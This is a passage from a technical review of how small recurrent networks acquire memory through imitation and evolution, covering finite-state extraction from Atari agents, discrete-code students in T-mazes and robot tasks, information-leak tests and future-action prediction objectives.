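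One Pong machine had a single decision point, where it chose among three loops of moves once per round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues tested whether such choices mattered by removing branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and keeping each cut that didn't lower the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, including Pong, they could remove every decision point without losing points, leaving only a fixed sequence of actions.

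The two accounts of Pong are compatible because the games were deterministic. If the same frames appear in the same order every time, an agent can find its place either from the current frame or by keeping track of the steps. Its play can therefore be reproduced both by a policy without memory, which relies entirely on the screen, and by a fixed sequence of actions, which doesn't use the screen.

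Minimisation is also loosely constrained in such games. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 383 states and 369 symbols, which allows about 141,000 combinations, but a deterministic game visits few of them. Minimisation can fill in the rest in any way, as it can for the inputs that never occur in Paull and Unger's circuits. To find out which source of information the original network used, one would have to change either the frame or the hidden state while holding the other fixed.

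If removing a branch doesn't lower the score, the score didn't depend on the observation there, but the network may still have used it. A student that had to copy the Pong player exactly would still need to reproduce the difference between odd and even rounds.

The method also works less well when situations are rare or varied. In Breakout, the extracted machine never learned to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and it scored at most 423 points, while the original network scored 773. In Lunar Lander, a landing task with randomness, pruning still left about 200 decision points. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes mostly produced different states, so the machines were hard to interpret.

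### Measuring a code that is the only path from the past

Li and colleagues avoid extraction by building students that pass only a discrete code from one step to the next. The code usually has 16 possible values, so they can estimate $H(C_t \mid O_t)$ by counting how often each value occurs with each observation, which they represent in a simplified, symbolic form.

The number of bits doesn't show whether a student has stored the right information. A student in the two-decision task could carry 2 bits about where the object started and nothing about either cue. Li and colleagues therefore check first whether the code is sufficient, using the classes $\Gamma_t$ that an exact student has to distinguish:

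$$S_t = 1 - \frac{H(\Gamma_t \mid C_t, O_t)}{H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t)}.$$

The score is 1 if the code and the observation together determine the class, and 0 if the code adds no information to the observation. During the first wait, a student that remembers the side but not the slot leaves 1 of the 2 bits uncertain, so it scores 0.5.

To pass, a run must score above 0.9 at every step of both waits where memory is required. It must also score above 0.9 on a similar measure at the first step of the grasp and of the placement, using the groups $G_t$ that determine the current action. For a cue with two equally likely values, a threshold of 0.9 allows an error rate of only about 1.3 per cent if the code is wrong equally often in both directions. The exact threshold made little difference. In one set of 160 runs, the same number passed at thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The passing runs all scored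 1.000 throughout the second wait, and the best of the others scored 0.37.

Li and colleagues calculate the surplus, $H(C_t \mid O_t) - H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t)$, only after this check. If a student carries 2.03 bits where 2 are required, the surplus is 0.03 bits. Without the check, a student that had forgotten the slot and carried only 1 bit would look more efficient than one that remembered everything.

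The measurement also requires that information pass from one time step to the next only through the code. Li and colleagues built other students around a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, and read a discrete code off its continuous hidden state. On the two-decision task, the code contained only 1.06 of the 2 bits an exact student needs. On a small symbolic task that also requires 2 bits, these students copied the teacher without error, but their codes contained between 0.9 and 1.9 bits. The rest of the information must have been in the continuous state, which the measurement did not cover.

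The continuous state can also restore a cue after the code seems to have lost it. Six GRU students passed when Li and colleagues checked only the second wait and the placement, but only one passed when they also checked the first wait and the grasp.

Koul and colleagues' method meets the single-path condition after step 3, because the hidden state must pass through the autoencoder. But the method then describes a modified copy of the original network.

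If information about the cue can reach the student's choice only through its code, and the observation doesn't reveal the cue, then a student that reliably chooses correctly must be storing that information in its code and using it. No intervention is needed to show this. However, the test applies only to students built this way, and their results don't show what an ordinary recurrent network would store.

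Entropy estimates can also be too low when they rest on few episodes. When Li and colleagues took account of the arm's position in half-centimetre cells, the measured memory in the first wait fell from 2.01 to 1.55 bits, but each cell contained only about five episodes. The estimate fell by almost exactly the same amount when they shuffled the codes among episodes with the same symbolic observation, which destroyed any real link to the position. The drop is therefore not evidence that the position revealed part of the code.

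*Memory Lens* (2016), by Christoph Dann, Katja Hofmann and Sebastian Nowozin, also examines how much memory an agent uses. Li and colleagues describe it as bounding the information relevant to an agent's actions, and say that their own target includes information the agent must keep for later.

### Cues that leak into the observation

All these methods can go wrong if the observation contains the cue and the researcher doesn't know it. Li and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding a leak. During the second wait of the two-decision task, they shifted the observed height of the held object slightly up or down, depending on the slot. The observation already contained about 2 millimetres of random noise. They trained 16 students for each size of leak.

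| Leak (mm) | Average task success | Students that chose the slot correctly | Of these, failed the memory check in the second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 15 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 14 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 16 | 4 |

With a 2-millimetre leak, most of the students that chose correctly did not have enough memory of the slot. Judged by success alone, they would have seemed to remember it better than the students without a leak.

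The 8-millimetre result is harder to interpret. Only four students failed the check in the second wait, because a code can copy the slot from the leak while it is visible. But 13 of the 16 failed the full test, which also covers the first wait, when there was no leak. They probably didn't carry the slot through the first wait but instead picked it up later, as an exact student may do when a cue reappears.

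Li and colleagues expected a leak to produce a low code rate, so before the experiment they decided to flag any student that chose the slot correctly with less than 0.9 bits of memory in the second wait. This rule caught only one of the 96 students, because codes that don't need to store the slot can store other information. Afterwards they tried flagging students that chose correctly but failed the memory check, as in the last column. On separate recordings without an added leak, the second rule flagged none of 166 correct students trained without extra supervision, and 18 of 627 correct students overall. It still needs an independent test because they chose it after seeing the results.

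A more direct check is to train a classifier on the observations, like the one that exposed the leak in the weighing task. Li and colleagues found another accidental leak in an early version of the hidden-mass task, where tiny differences in how the gripper touched the object revealed its mass with 79 to 93 per cent accuracy. They removed the leak by adding sensor noise and attaching the object without contact.

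## Does copying actions alone produce the memory?

Copying actions alone can give a small recurrent network a memory, but the success rate ranges from every run in some experiments to none in others. The evidence comes mainly from two groups. Koul and colleagues trained very small networks by imitation to check their extraction method, and nearly all of them copied their teachers perfectly. Li and colleagues trained most of their students eight or sixteen times from different random starts, so they could also count the failures.

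### Keeping count

In the Mode Counter tasks of Koul and colleagues, the environment is always in one of four modes, and each mode has its own correct action. A mode lasts a fixed number of steps before another takes over. The agent never sees the mode itself, only a number between 0 and 1. On some steps the number falls in the quarter of the range that belongs to the current mode, and on all others it is random. The three versions differ in when the number is informative:

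- In Amnesia, each mode lasts one step and the number always identifies it, so the agent needs no memory.
- In Blind, the number is always random but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps.
- In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and the number identifies it only on the first. Chance decides which mode comes next. The agent has to remember the current mode and also count, or it won't know when to trust the number again.

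Each network passed the number through four units to an eight-unit GRU, and the GRU's output set the probabilities of the four actions. The best policy for each task was known, so the networks learned by imitating it. All three networks matched every action in the recordings and appeared to act optimally on their own.

For Blind, this already implies memory. The observations contain no information about the mode, so a student without memory does best by always choosing the most common action. The smallest correct machine for Blind has ten states. If these are the ten steps of one cycle through all four modes, the most common mode takes at most seven of them, so a student without memory could match at most 70 per cent of the teacher's actions.

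The finite-state machines that Koul and colleagues extracted from the networks are consistent with this. The Amnesia machine had four states, and each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state was. The network could have carried information forward, but its actions didn't depend on any such information. The Blind machine had ten states and ignored the observations. The Tracker machine had ten states and responded to four kinds of observation, but of the four attempts to extract it, the one with the tightest compression gave a machine with 50 states that was right 98 per cent of the time.

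All the other machines were identical to the smallest correct ones, so the networks distinguished every situation that mattered. They may also have stored other information, which this comparison wouldn't reveal because the method merges states that lead to the same behaviour. Before merging, the three correct Tracker machines had between 23 and 91 states.

Koul and colleagues also used imitation to train ten-unit GRUs on seven tasks that involved accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. The training strings had up to 50 digits, and half of them were acceptable. On 100 new strings, six of the networks made no mistakes. The seventh, which had to check whether the numbers of 1s and 0s differed by a multiple of three, was right 99 per cent of the time. These tasks require a different kind of memory from a T-maze. A network that checks whether both digits occur an even number of times needs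 to store only 2 bits, but it must change one of them after every digit.

So eight or ten recurrent units can be enough. Koul and colleagues describe one trained network per task and don't report how many attempts each took, so we can't tell from their paper how often such training fails.

### One cue and one turn

Li and colleagues used Ni and colleagues' passive T-maze unchanged. They trained each kind of student eight times on 256 recorded episodes of a scripted teacher, then let each trained student choose its own actions in the maze. A run succeeded if the student reached the goal in at least 99 of 100 episodes.

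| Student | 10 cells | 20 cells | 50 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU with 128 units | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| GRU with 8 units | not tested | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GRU with 4 units | not tested | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Student with a 16-state code | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The 128-unit GRU, trained with no extra objective and no penalty on stored information, is the clearest case of plain imitation producing a memory. The cue appears only in the first observation, so a network that turns correctly a hundred steps later must have carried the cue in its hidden state. Nobody has looked at how the hidden state stores the cue.

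The reason the smaller GRUs failed is less clear. A single unit could hold one bit, so eight units are enough in principle. Li and colleagues shrank the hidden state along with the network that processes the observation and the one that chooses the action, so any of the three reductions could be the cause.

At 20 cells, the 8-unit GRUs averaged 47 per cent, about what guessing at the junction would give. At 100 cells, they averaged 35 per cent and the 4-unit GRUs averaged 18 per cent. Both scores are below the guessing rate, so many of those students must have gone wrong in the corridor or failed to turn at all, which are not failures of memory.

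The students with a 16-state code averaged between 46 and 53 per cent, so most of them probably walked to the junction and guessed. A 16-state code can hold 4 bits, and the maze requires only 1.

### Longer delays and more bits

Li and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with 512 recorded episodes and a stricter criterion. The student had to reach the goal in 99 per cent of 200 episodes, and its code had to pass the memory test at every step in the corridor. Two of eight runs passed at 10 cells, and none passed at 20 or 50. These counts shouldn't be added to the earlier ones, because both the training data and the criterion changed.

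They applied the same two-part criterion to an unmodified memory chain. The numbers below are again out of eight runs.

| Bits to remember | Delay 10 | Delay 30 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

At the shortest delay, the number of bits made little difference. At a delay of 30, more runs passed with one bit than with two or three, and at 100 none passed. The student was always tested at the delay it had trained on, so the failed runs show that it didn't learn the memory, not that it couldn't extend it to a longer delay.

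Results were better in a cue corridor that Li and colleagues built themselves. It works like a T-maze, except that the first observation also shows an irrelevant texture, and in one version the cue has four possible values instead of two. The students again had 16-state codes, but they trained slightly longer, with the numbers behind the code kept within fixed limits and a heavier penalty on stored information. To pass, a student had to keep the cue in its code throughout the corridor and turn correctly. It did not also have to reach a set success rate in closed loop.

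| Bits to remember | 5 cells | 10 cells | 20 cells | 40 cells | 80 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The count falls steadily to zero with two bits, but with one bit it falls and then rises between 40 and 80 cells, probably by chance. If four of eight runs succeed, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying success rate is 22 to 79 per cent, so a difference of two runs is very weak evidence of a real difference.

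The signpost corridor, where the agent crosses two halls and turns after each, gave a similar result. Without the sideways drift, all eight runs passed when the second hall had 1 or 3 cells, and four or five passed when it had 6 to 20. Lengthening the first hall, where the student has to hold both bits, reduced the number of passing runs more. Two runs passed when it had 8 cells, and none passed when it had 15.

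### Robots with two decisions

Among robot tasks that require memory, the most students passed the memory test on the version of the displayed-number task where the grasp depends on which quarter of the range the number is in and the placement depends on which half. The number appears in binary for three steps. The robot grasps the object three steps later and places it about 20 steps after the display. With 32, 128 and 512 possible numbers, 8, 7 and 8 out of eight plain students passed, and each student got the same result on a fresh set of recordings. In closed loop, the students completed the task 94, 85 and 87 per cent of the time.

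Li and colleagues trained the student on 448 episodes, so at least 64 of the 512 numbers never appeared in training. The quarter depends on only two binary digits, so these gaps matter less if the student has learned to use those two digits and ignore the rest.

When the placement depended on the eighth of the range instead of the half, only 6 of 24 plain runs passed. In that case, the student needed a third binary digit, which it would not use until the placement.

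In the original two-decision task, where the side and the slot are independent cues, the share of students that pass depends a good deal on the recordings. Two sets of recordings had the same six-step wait between the grasp and the placement and the same number of training episodes, but 5 of 8 students passed on one set and 5 of 16 on the other.

Students in this task rarely forgot both cues, and those that failed typically forgot only one. In a series of runs with different waits, Li and colleagues checked each cue only when the student needed it. The grasp came three steps after the cues, when between 42 and 45 of 48 students still had the side, depending on the training method. The placement came between 19 and 33 steps after the cues. By then, only 1, 3 and 1 of 16 plain students still had the slot with waits of 6, 10 and 20 steps, respectively.

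The same thing happened when students saw the task through a camera. With a 20-step wait before the placement, they chose the correct side at least 97 per cent of the time but the correct slot only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. One of the 16 plain students passed the full test, and the group completed the whole task in 14 per cent of attempts. With a six-step wait, 2 of 8 passed.

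Ordinary recurrent states did better than discrete codes on the weighing task, as in the T-maze. After a six-step wait, plain students with a code chose the correct side 51 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for students that also had a continuous GRU state. After 20 steps, the figures were 24 and 50 per cent, with chance at 25 per cent. In the hidden-mass task, all eight plain students passed at every number of masses, but that task requires no memory during the grasp.

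### Was the penalty on storage to blame?

Training penalised the coded students, but not the GRUs in the T-maze, for storing information. Perhaps forgetting the cue gave the coded students a lower training loss than storing it.

A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty. Carrying one bit through a corridor of $L$ cells costs about $\beta$ per cell, or $\beta L$ bits in total. Without the bit, the student loses 1 bit at the junction. If the imitation loss is logarithmic, remembering is worthwhile as long as

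$$\beta L < 1.$$

In the passive T-maze $\beta$ was 0.001, so the penalty for remembering the cue over 50 cells was 0.05 bits, while the gain was 1 bit. In the cue corridor $\beta$ was 0.01, so the penalty for remembering one bit over 80 cells was 0.8 bits, only slightly less than the 1-bit gain.

Removing the penalty did not help much either. On one set of recordings of the two-decision task, 6 of 8 students passed without it and 5 of 8 with it. In the signpost corridor with 4, 16 and 64 possible goals, 8, 7 and 6 of 8 students passed without the penalty, and 7, 4 and 6 passed with it. There may be a small effect, but eight runs per setting are too few to establish one. The 8-unit and 4-unit GRUs, which do not use a penalised code, also failed.

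The penalty clearly did harm in one experiment, which used the teacher that acts partly at random, going left with probability $p$ after two of three hidden states and $1-p$ after the third. When $p$ was 0.7, 4 of 8 runs without a penalty learned to tell the third state from the other two, but none did with a $\beta$ of 0.01 or more. When $p$ was 0.9, which made the states easier to tell apart by the teacher's behaviour, 6 of 8 runs succeeded without the penalty and 1 to 4 of 8 with it.

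With $p$ at 0.7, remembering the distinction saves about 0.1 bits, and at a $\beta$ of 0.01 the penalty for carrying it for the required two steps is only about 0.02. Remembering was therefore still the better option, but the student forgot the distinction in every run. Apparently, a penalty too small to make forgetting optimal can still stop training from finding the memory. The penalty may have had a similar effect in the T-maze, where Li and colleagues report no runs without it.

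### Why eight units were enough in one task and not in another

A GRU with eight units learned to count in Mode Counter, but GRUs of the same size failed in every T-maze they were tried on. The Mode Counter networks also had only four units for processing the observation, so small size alone can't explain the T-maze failures.

One possible explanation is how often the student needs its memory. In Blind, every action depends on it. If the modes form one cycle of ten steps, a student without memory loses between 1.4 and 2.0 bits per step, depending on how the steps are divided among the modes. In a T-maze with 20 cells, it loses 1 bit over 21 steps, or about 0.05 bits per step. The incentive to remember is about 30 to 40 times stronger in Blind. But in Mode Counter, unlike the T-maze, the student also uses what it has stored almost immediately. In Tracker, the mode identified on one step determines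 the action on the next.

No experiment separates these two differences directly, but the robot tasks offer a partial test. In both the displayed-number task and the two-decision task, the student needs 2 bits before the grasp and 1 bit after it, and the placement comes about 20 steps or more after the cue. The main difference is that in the number task, the grasp uses the number's quarter after three steps, and the quarter determines the half. In the two-decision task, no action uses the slot until the placement. At least 7 of 8 students passed the number task, while at most 3 of 16 plain students still had the slot in the two-decision task.

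This suggests that a student is more likely to keep a piece of information for a late action if an early action also depends on it. The version with eighths fits this pattern, since no early action depends on its third digit and most runs failed to keep that digit. But that version also required more bits in total, and the two main tasks differed in their displays and in how strictly their students were checked.

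Students don't need to use a cue early to learn it, because the 128-unit GRU learned a cue that it needed only once, a hundred steps later. Students with a 16-state code also learned such a cue in the cue corridor, where all eight runs passed at 10 cells. In the passive T-maze, with the same length and number of code states, only one run in eight succeeded. Both tasks have one cue and one turn, so the difference must come from the details of the mazes, the criteria or the training. The penalty doesn't explain it, because it was heavier in the cue corridor, where the students did better.

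Training settings alone can have effects this large. In the signpost corridor, Li and colleagues also trained students that had a continuous GRU state. At most 2 of 8 passed at one learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, while 7 of 8 passed at a rate ten times higher. The 8-unit GRUs in the T-maze might have succeeded under other settings. Differences in training could also explain the Mode Counter results, since Koul and colleagues don't report how many recordings they used or how long they trained.

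### Memory from rewards

Small recurrent networks can also acquire memory without a teacher. In the closest counterpart to the T-maze results, Osband and colleagues' agent learned from rewards to recall one bit over delays of up to 30 steps. Two other studies used evolution, which selects whole networks by their total reward and does not correct individual actions.

In *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, Lakhman and Burtsev (2012) placed agents in a world described by eight bits. An agent could flip one bit per step, and particular sequences of flips earned rewards. A collected reward took 30 steps to regain its full value. The agents saw all eight bits but not their rewards, which affected only how many offspring they had. The first networks had a single neuron between input and output, and later ones grew by duplicating neurons.

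After evolution, some agents took different actions in the same state, depending on what they had done before. An agent that sees the whole state and has no memory would always respond to it in the same way, so the difference must have come from inside the network. One agent alternated between two cycles of actions, which gave the rewards on one cycle time to recover while it went round the other. Lakhman and Burtsev compared histories that led to different actions and found memories that reached back at least four states.

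The networks held memory in two ways. In some, signals circulated through recurrent connections and activated different groups of neurons depending on the history. In others, the output of one neuron drifted slowly until it fell below the threshold for sending a signal, which started the second part of the behaviour. This second kind of memory could last up to 30 states, but it worked more like a timer than a record of a particular event.

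A second study provides weaker evidence. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021) evolved a network with 50 recurrent neurons to steer a simulated robot through a maze with four reward paths. They say they aimed to replicate the behaviour of rats, but they did not select networks for matching a rat's choices. A robot scored one point for each new reward and up to one more for returning home afterwards, for a maximum of 5, and lost 0.2 for each repeated visit.

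The best networks from five evolutionary runs averaged 3.65 in later trials, which is not clearly better than chance. A robot that chose among the four paths at random and had time for five trips would average about 3.7. Five trips is realistic because the best robots needed fewer than 3,500 steps on average and the limit was 5,000.

Zou and colleagues also tried to infer the robot's path from the activity of its neurons. Before the first junction, they could predict which of four paths it was about to take 41 per cent of the time (chance is 25 per cent). On the way home, they could not tell better than chance which of two possible paths it had just taken, which is information it needs to avoid repeats. Shuffling the recurrent weights at every step lowered the score to 2.95, but shuffling the input or output weights lowered it about as much, so the drop isn't evidence of memory in particular.

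Evolution also used far more experience than imitation did. In the study by Lakhman and Burtsev, 250 agents lived for 250 steps in each of 5,000 generations, or about 310 million steps in total. The 128-unit GRU learned the 50-cell T-maze from 256 recordings of 51 steps each, or about 13,000 steps, although it trained on them many times. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and none of these studies trained the same network on the same task with both evolution and imitation.

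Parisotto and Salakhutdinov's actor-learner distillation (2021) combines the two approaches: a small recurrent network copies a larger transformer that learns from rewards. The small network learns from the transformer's action probabilities, so its success would not show that a record of the chosen actions is enough to produce memory.

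## Why does training often miss the memory, and what helps?

Many of the students that failed the memory tests had enough room for the memory, and the recordings contained everything they needed. In the two-decision task, Li and colleagues also tested a network that could look back over its whole history instead of carrying a 16-state code. It made the right choices on recorded runs in every setting they tried. The compact students seem to have trouble finding the memory during training.

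### Writing, keeping and reading

A student in a T-maze has to write the cue into its hidden state, keep it there along the corridor and use it at the junction. Doing only one or two of these does not lower its loss.

A simplified student shows what this does to the gradient. Suppose the cue is +1 or −1 and the student writes $w$ times the cue into a single number. Each of the $L$ steps in the corridor multiplies that number by $k$, and at the junction the student multiplies it by $r$ to decide how strongly to favour one turn. Its log-odds for the correct turn are then $z = w\,k^L r$, and its loss at the junction is

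$$\ell = \log_2(1 + e^{-z}), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = -\frac{k^L r}{(1+e^{z})\ln 2}.$$

If $r$ is zero, the gradient for $w$ is zero, because writing a cue doesn't help if nothing reads it. Likewise, if $w$ is zero, the gradient for $r$ is zero, because there is no cue to read. Networks start from random weights, so neither is likely to be exactly zero, but the signal can still be tiny. With $w$ and $r$ both at 0.1 and perfect keeping ($k = 1$), the trace of the cue lowers the loss at the junction by 0.007 bits. If each step keeps only nine tenths of the number, the reduction after 20 steps is less than 0.001 bits. After 50 steps, the fraction that remains, $k^L$, is 0.005.

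A GRU can learn to hold a number almost unchanged, which keeps $k$ close to 1 and may be why the 128-unit GRUs succeeded even at 100 cells. Training faces a further obstacle with Li and colleagues' coded students, which compute a vector at each step and replace it with the nearest of 16 stored vectors. A small change in the weights usually leads to the same stored vector, so the loss doesn't change, and training has to rely on an approximate gradient that ignores the replacement. To make information easier to keep, the students compute each new vector by adding a change to the old one. When Li and colleagues removed this feature, none of eight runs passed.

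In the 50-cell T-maze, Li and colleagues' training runs either captured the cue early and kept it until the junction or ended up with a code that contained no information about it. This is roughly what one would expect if memory helps only once all its parts work together. Li and colleagues conclude that the training signal over long delays is an important bottleneck, but they don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

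### Longer delays and more information

Across 320 runs of coded students on the two-decision task, the chance of passing fell as the delay grew. In a logistic fit, each extra step of delay lowered the log-odds of passing by 0.146 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.18), which multiplies the odds by about 0.86. A student with an even chance of passing at one delay would therefore have about a 19 per cent chance if the delay were ten steps longer.

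Li and colleagues call this figure descriptive because the runs also differed in other settings. It varies between tasks, too. In the signpost corridor, the log-odds fell by 0.11 per step for students without extra help. In the cue corridor, they fell by 0.03 per step with one bit to remember and by 0.21 with two, so the delay seems to matter more when students have more to remember.

Few plain students in the two-decision task kept the slot even with the shortest wait, so the effect of delay alone is hard to see. The decline is clearer among students that Li and colleagues trained with an extra prediction objective and a temporary scaffold, a continuous recurrent state that they gradually removed before testing. Of these students, 10 of 16 kept the slot with a wait of 6 steps, 7 of 16 with 10 steps, and 0 of 16 with 20 steps.

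The amount of irrelevant information also matters. In one version of the two-decision task, the robot sees a number with 16 or 32 possible values, and the side and the slot each depend on a two-way division of those values. The student still needs only 2 bits, but no student trained from scratch passed without extra supervision. A large number of possible values is not a problem by itself, because nearly all plain students passed the quarter-and-half version of the displayed-number task even with 512.

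More training did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues doubled the number of updates from 10,000 to 20,000, and still none of eight students passed with a 20-step wait or with 16 displayed values. They also tried a curriculum, in which training starts with an easy version of a task and moves to harder ones, by taking students that had the scaffold and had already trained on a six-step wait and training them further on harder versions. Of eight students in each setting, only 2 passed with a 10-step wait, 1 with a 20-step wait, 2 with 16 displayed values and none with 32. In a pooled comparison, the curriculum made success less likely. Splitting any memory state that combined histories with different futures, which is close to how the theory finds the minimum memory, did not change the number of successful runs.

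A scaffold that removes the difficulty in one maze may do nothing in another, even though both tasks require a student to carry a cue down a corridor. In the signpost corridor, all eight scaffolded students passed at every distance up to 25 steps. In the passive T-maze, no scaffolded student solved the task at 20 cells or more, and none of eight passed from camera images.

### Predicting later actions

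Future-behaviour supervision was the most successful addition that Li and colleagues tried on the two-decision task. It requires the student to use the remembered information long before it has to act on it. During training, a separate prediction head in the student predicts what the teacher will do at some later step, using only the current observation and the current code. If the student has already lost the slot during the first wait, the head can't predict the placement and the loss rises immediately. The gradient that teaches the student to store the slot then crosses only a few steps, or none.

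The method works in four stages:

1. Train a forecaster, a transformer that sees the history up to each step, to predict the teacher's later actions from the recordings. Before the cues appear, it can only predict an average over the possible actions.
2. At each step $t$ of the student's training, pick a random number of steps $j$ to look ahead.
3. Penalise the student's prediction head $q_\psi$ for differing from the forecaster's prediction $\tilde a_{t,j}$.
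4. Discard the forecaster and the head before testing.

The added loss is

$$L_{\text{future}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,j}\left[\mathbf{1}_{t+j\le T}\,\big\lVert q_\psi(O_t, C_t, j) - \tilde a_{t,j}(H_t)\big\rVert^2\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{t+j\le T}$ leaves out steps after the end of the episode. Nobody has to label the cues or say which decisions depend on them. Li and colleagues also tested a version that uses more knowledge of the task and asks only for the first action of the grasp and of the placement.

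The added loss had full weight for the first 60 per cent of training and was then reduced to zero by the 80 per cent mark, a procedure called annealing. For the last fifth, only the imitation loss and the storage penalty remained, which let training remove much of the extra information that predicting had led the student to store.

The table shows how many of eight students passed the full memory test. The last two columns are for the versions with 16 and 32 displayed values.

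| Added training target | 6-step wait | 10-step wait | 20-step wait | 16 values | 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best variant) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal state of a full-history network | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First grasp and placement actions | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Action at a random later step | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

With random later steps, 36 of 40 students passed, and retesting on fresh recordings changed no student's result. In closed loop, these groups completed the task 79 to 99 per cent of the time.

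The method also helped students that saw the task through a camera. Li and colleagues chose the annealing schedule using eight runs with a 20-step wait, then trained eight more without changing anything. Six of the new runs passed, compared with none of the eight plain students, and average closed-loop success was 57 per cent, up from 8 per cent for the plain students. The second set of runs matters because the schedule was picked as the best of three, so its first result could have been partly luck.

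On tasks that Li and colleagues did not design, the method allowed longer delays but did not remove the limit. In the passive T-maze, all eight students succeeded at 10 cells, seven at 20, five at 50 and none at 100. In the memory chain with one bit, all eight passed at delays of 10 and 30, but only two passed at 100. With two or three bits, none passed at 100.

These successes show that the same code, trained on the same recordings, can hold the required memory. They don't show that plain imitation produces memory, because the added loss directly rewards the student for storing information about the past, while plain imitation rewards this only through the action that eventually depends on it. Most students kept their memory through the last fifth of training, so imitation can often maintain a memory that it would not have produced by itself.

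### What makes a useful prediction target

Predicting the future works only if the target is informative. When Li and colleagues used the recorded first grasp and placement actions directly as targets, 7 of 8 students passed with a 20-step wait. None passed when the targets were the recorded actions at all later steps, predicted from the start of the episode. Before the cues appear, those actions depend on information that no student could have yet, so the forecaster's average is easier to learn.

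The forecaster doesn't have to be very accurate. One trained for 100 steps instead of 3,000 picked the wrong pending action 8 per cent of the time, yet all eight students that learned from it passed. Consistent errors did much more damage. When Li and colleagues gave 5 per cent of the training episodes the forecast for a different combination of cues, only two of eight students passed, and with 10 per cent none did.

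In some tasks, the later action also can't be predicted from the cue. Suppose a robot has to pick up the red cup, and someone rearranges the cups during the wait. The robot needs to remember "red", but it can't know which way its arm will move until it sees the new arrangement. Training it to predict arm movements from the current code alone would then do little to make it store the colour.

Li and colleagues also tried an objective without this weakness. Its prediction head receives the observations and actions between now and the later step, so its input could include where the red cup had gone. In theory, a student that minimises the ideal form of this objective distinguishes all the histories it needs to. In training, though, this objective was less effective than the other one. It helped only modestly on the two-decision task and left the T-maze results at 1, 0 and 0 of eight for 20,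 50 and 100 cells.

The internal state of a network that already performs the task was among the worst training targets, although it seems the most direct. Li and colleagues trained the student's code to reproduce the full-history transformer's internal state at each step, and at most 2 of 8 students passed in any setting.

They attribute this to the difference between the information needed for the current action and the information needed for later ones. While the robot waits, the transformer doesn't have to represent the slot in its current state, because it can look back at the cue later. A student that copies this state may learn nothing about the slot, and it has no history to look back at. A useful target for a recurrent student must therefore contain the information the student will need later, even if the network that supplies the target doesn't need to hold it yet.

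### Spare memory states

A student may also learn a memory more easily if it has more memory states than the task requires. Eight states are enough in principle for the displayed-number task where the placement depends on which eighth of the range the number falls in. Li and colleagues trained 24 students with each of five code sizes, and supervised the first grasp and placement actions in all of them.

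| Available states | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students that passed, of 24 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 23 |

The successful students stored between 2.99 and 3.14 bits on average, close to the 3 bits required, so they didn't succeed by storing much more. The spare states probably make the search easier. With exactly eight states, each eighth of the range needs its own state, and a single unused or duplicated state forces two of the eighths to share. With 24, training can waste several states and still separate all eight.

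This may help explain why small networks fail at tasks they could solve in principle, but the experiment can't show that for plain imitation because all these students had extra supervision. More states also don't guarantee good control. Even with 24 states, students completed the task only 60 per cent of the time when they controlled the robot themselves.

### Failing to write and failing to keep

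A student that chooses wrongly after a wait may have lost the information during the wait or never stored it properly. The weighing task distinguishes these two failures because Li and colleagues measured the code from when the robot put the object down until it grasped the object again.

Only 1 of 8 plain students passed with a six-step wait, and none passed with a 20-step wait. The failed students stored too little information about the mass, but they kept what they had stored while they waited. Their sufficiency score was typically 0.75 at the start and stayed there until the grasp, with 1.5 bits in the code. This would happen if two neighbouring masses shared a state. With four equally likely masses, merging two leaves 1 bit of uncertainty half the time. That is an average of 0.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the mass, which gives a score of $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$.

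The mass is harder to read than a displayed cue because the arm's height differs by only 7.5 to 15 millimetres between neighbouring masses, and the sensor adds about 2 millimetres of noise. When Li and colleagues had the robot hold the object for eight steps instead of four and kept the wait at six steps, the number of plain students that passed rose from 1 of 8 to 4 of 8.

Extra supervision also helped most when it covered the weighing. When the student had to predict the later grasp and placement from the first step of the episode onwards, 8 of 8 passed with a wait of 6 steps and 7 of 8 with a wait of 20. When it had to predict them only from the last step of the weighing onwards, 3 of 8 and 2 of 8 passed. Supervision with random later steps, which had worked well in the two-decision task, gave only 2 of 8 and 0 of 8.

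The students with the best memory were not the best at the task. All eight students supervised from the first step passed the memory test, but with a six-step wait they completed the task 10 per cent of the time in closed loop, compared with 37 per cent for plain students. Their average error in copying the arm's movements during the weighing was 0.078, compared with 0.002 to 0.004 for plain students. In the run with the clumsy partial grasp, the robot lifted the object 100 to 165 millimetres instead of about 200.

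When the scripted teacher did the weighing, these students almost always chose the correct side after a six-step wait, and with a 20-step wait their accuracy rose from 32 to 93 per cent. They could evidently store the mass and use it later if the teacher produced a clear measurement. They still completed the whole task only 38 and 13 per cent of the time, because they also had trouble gripping and moving heavy objects.

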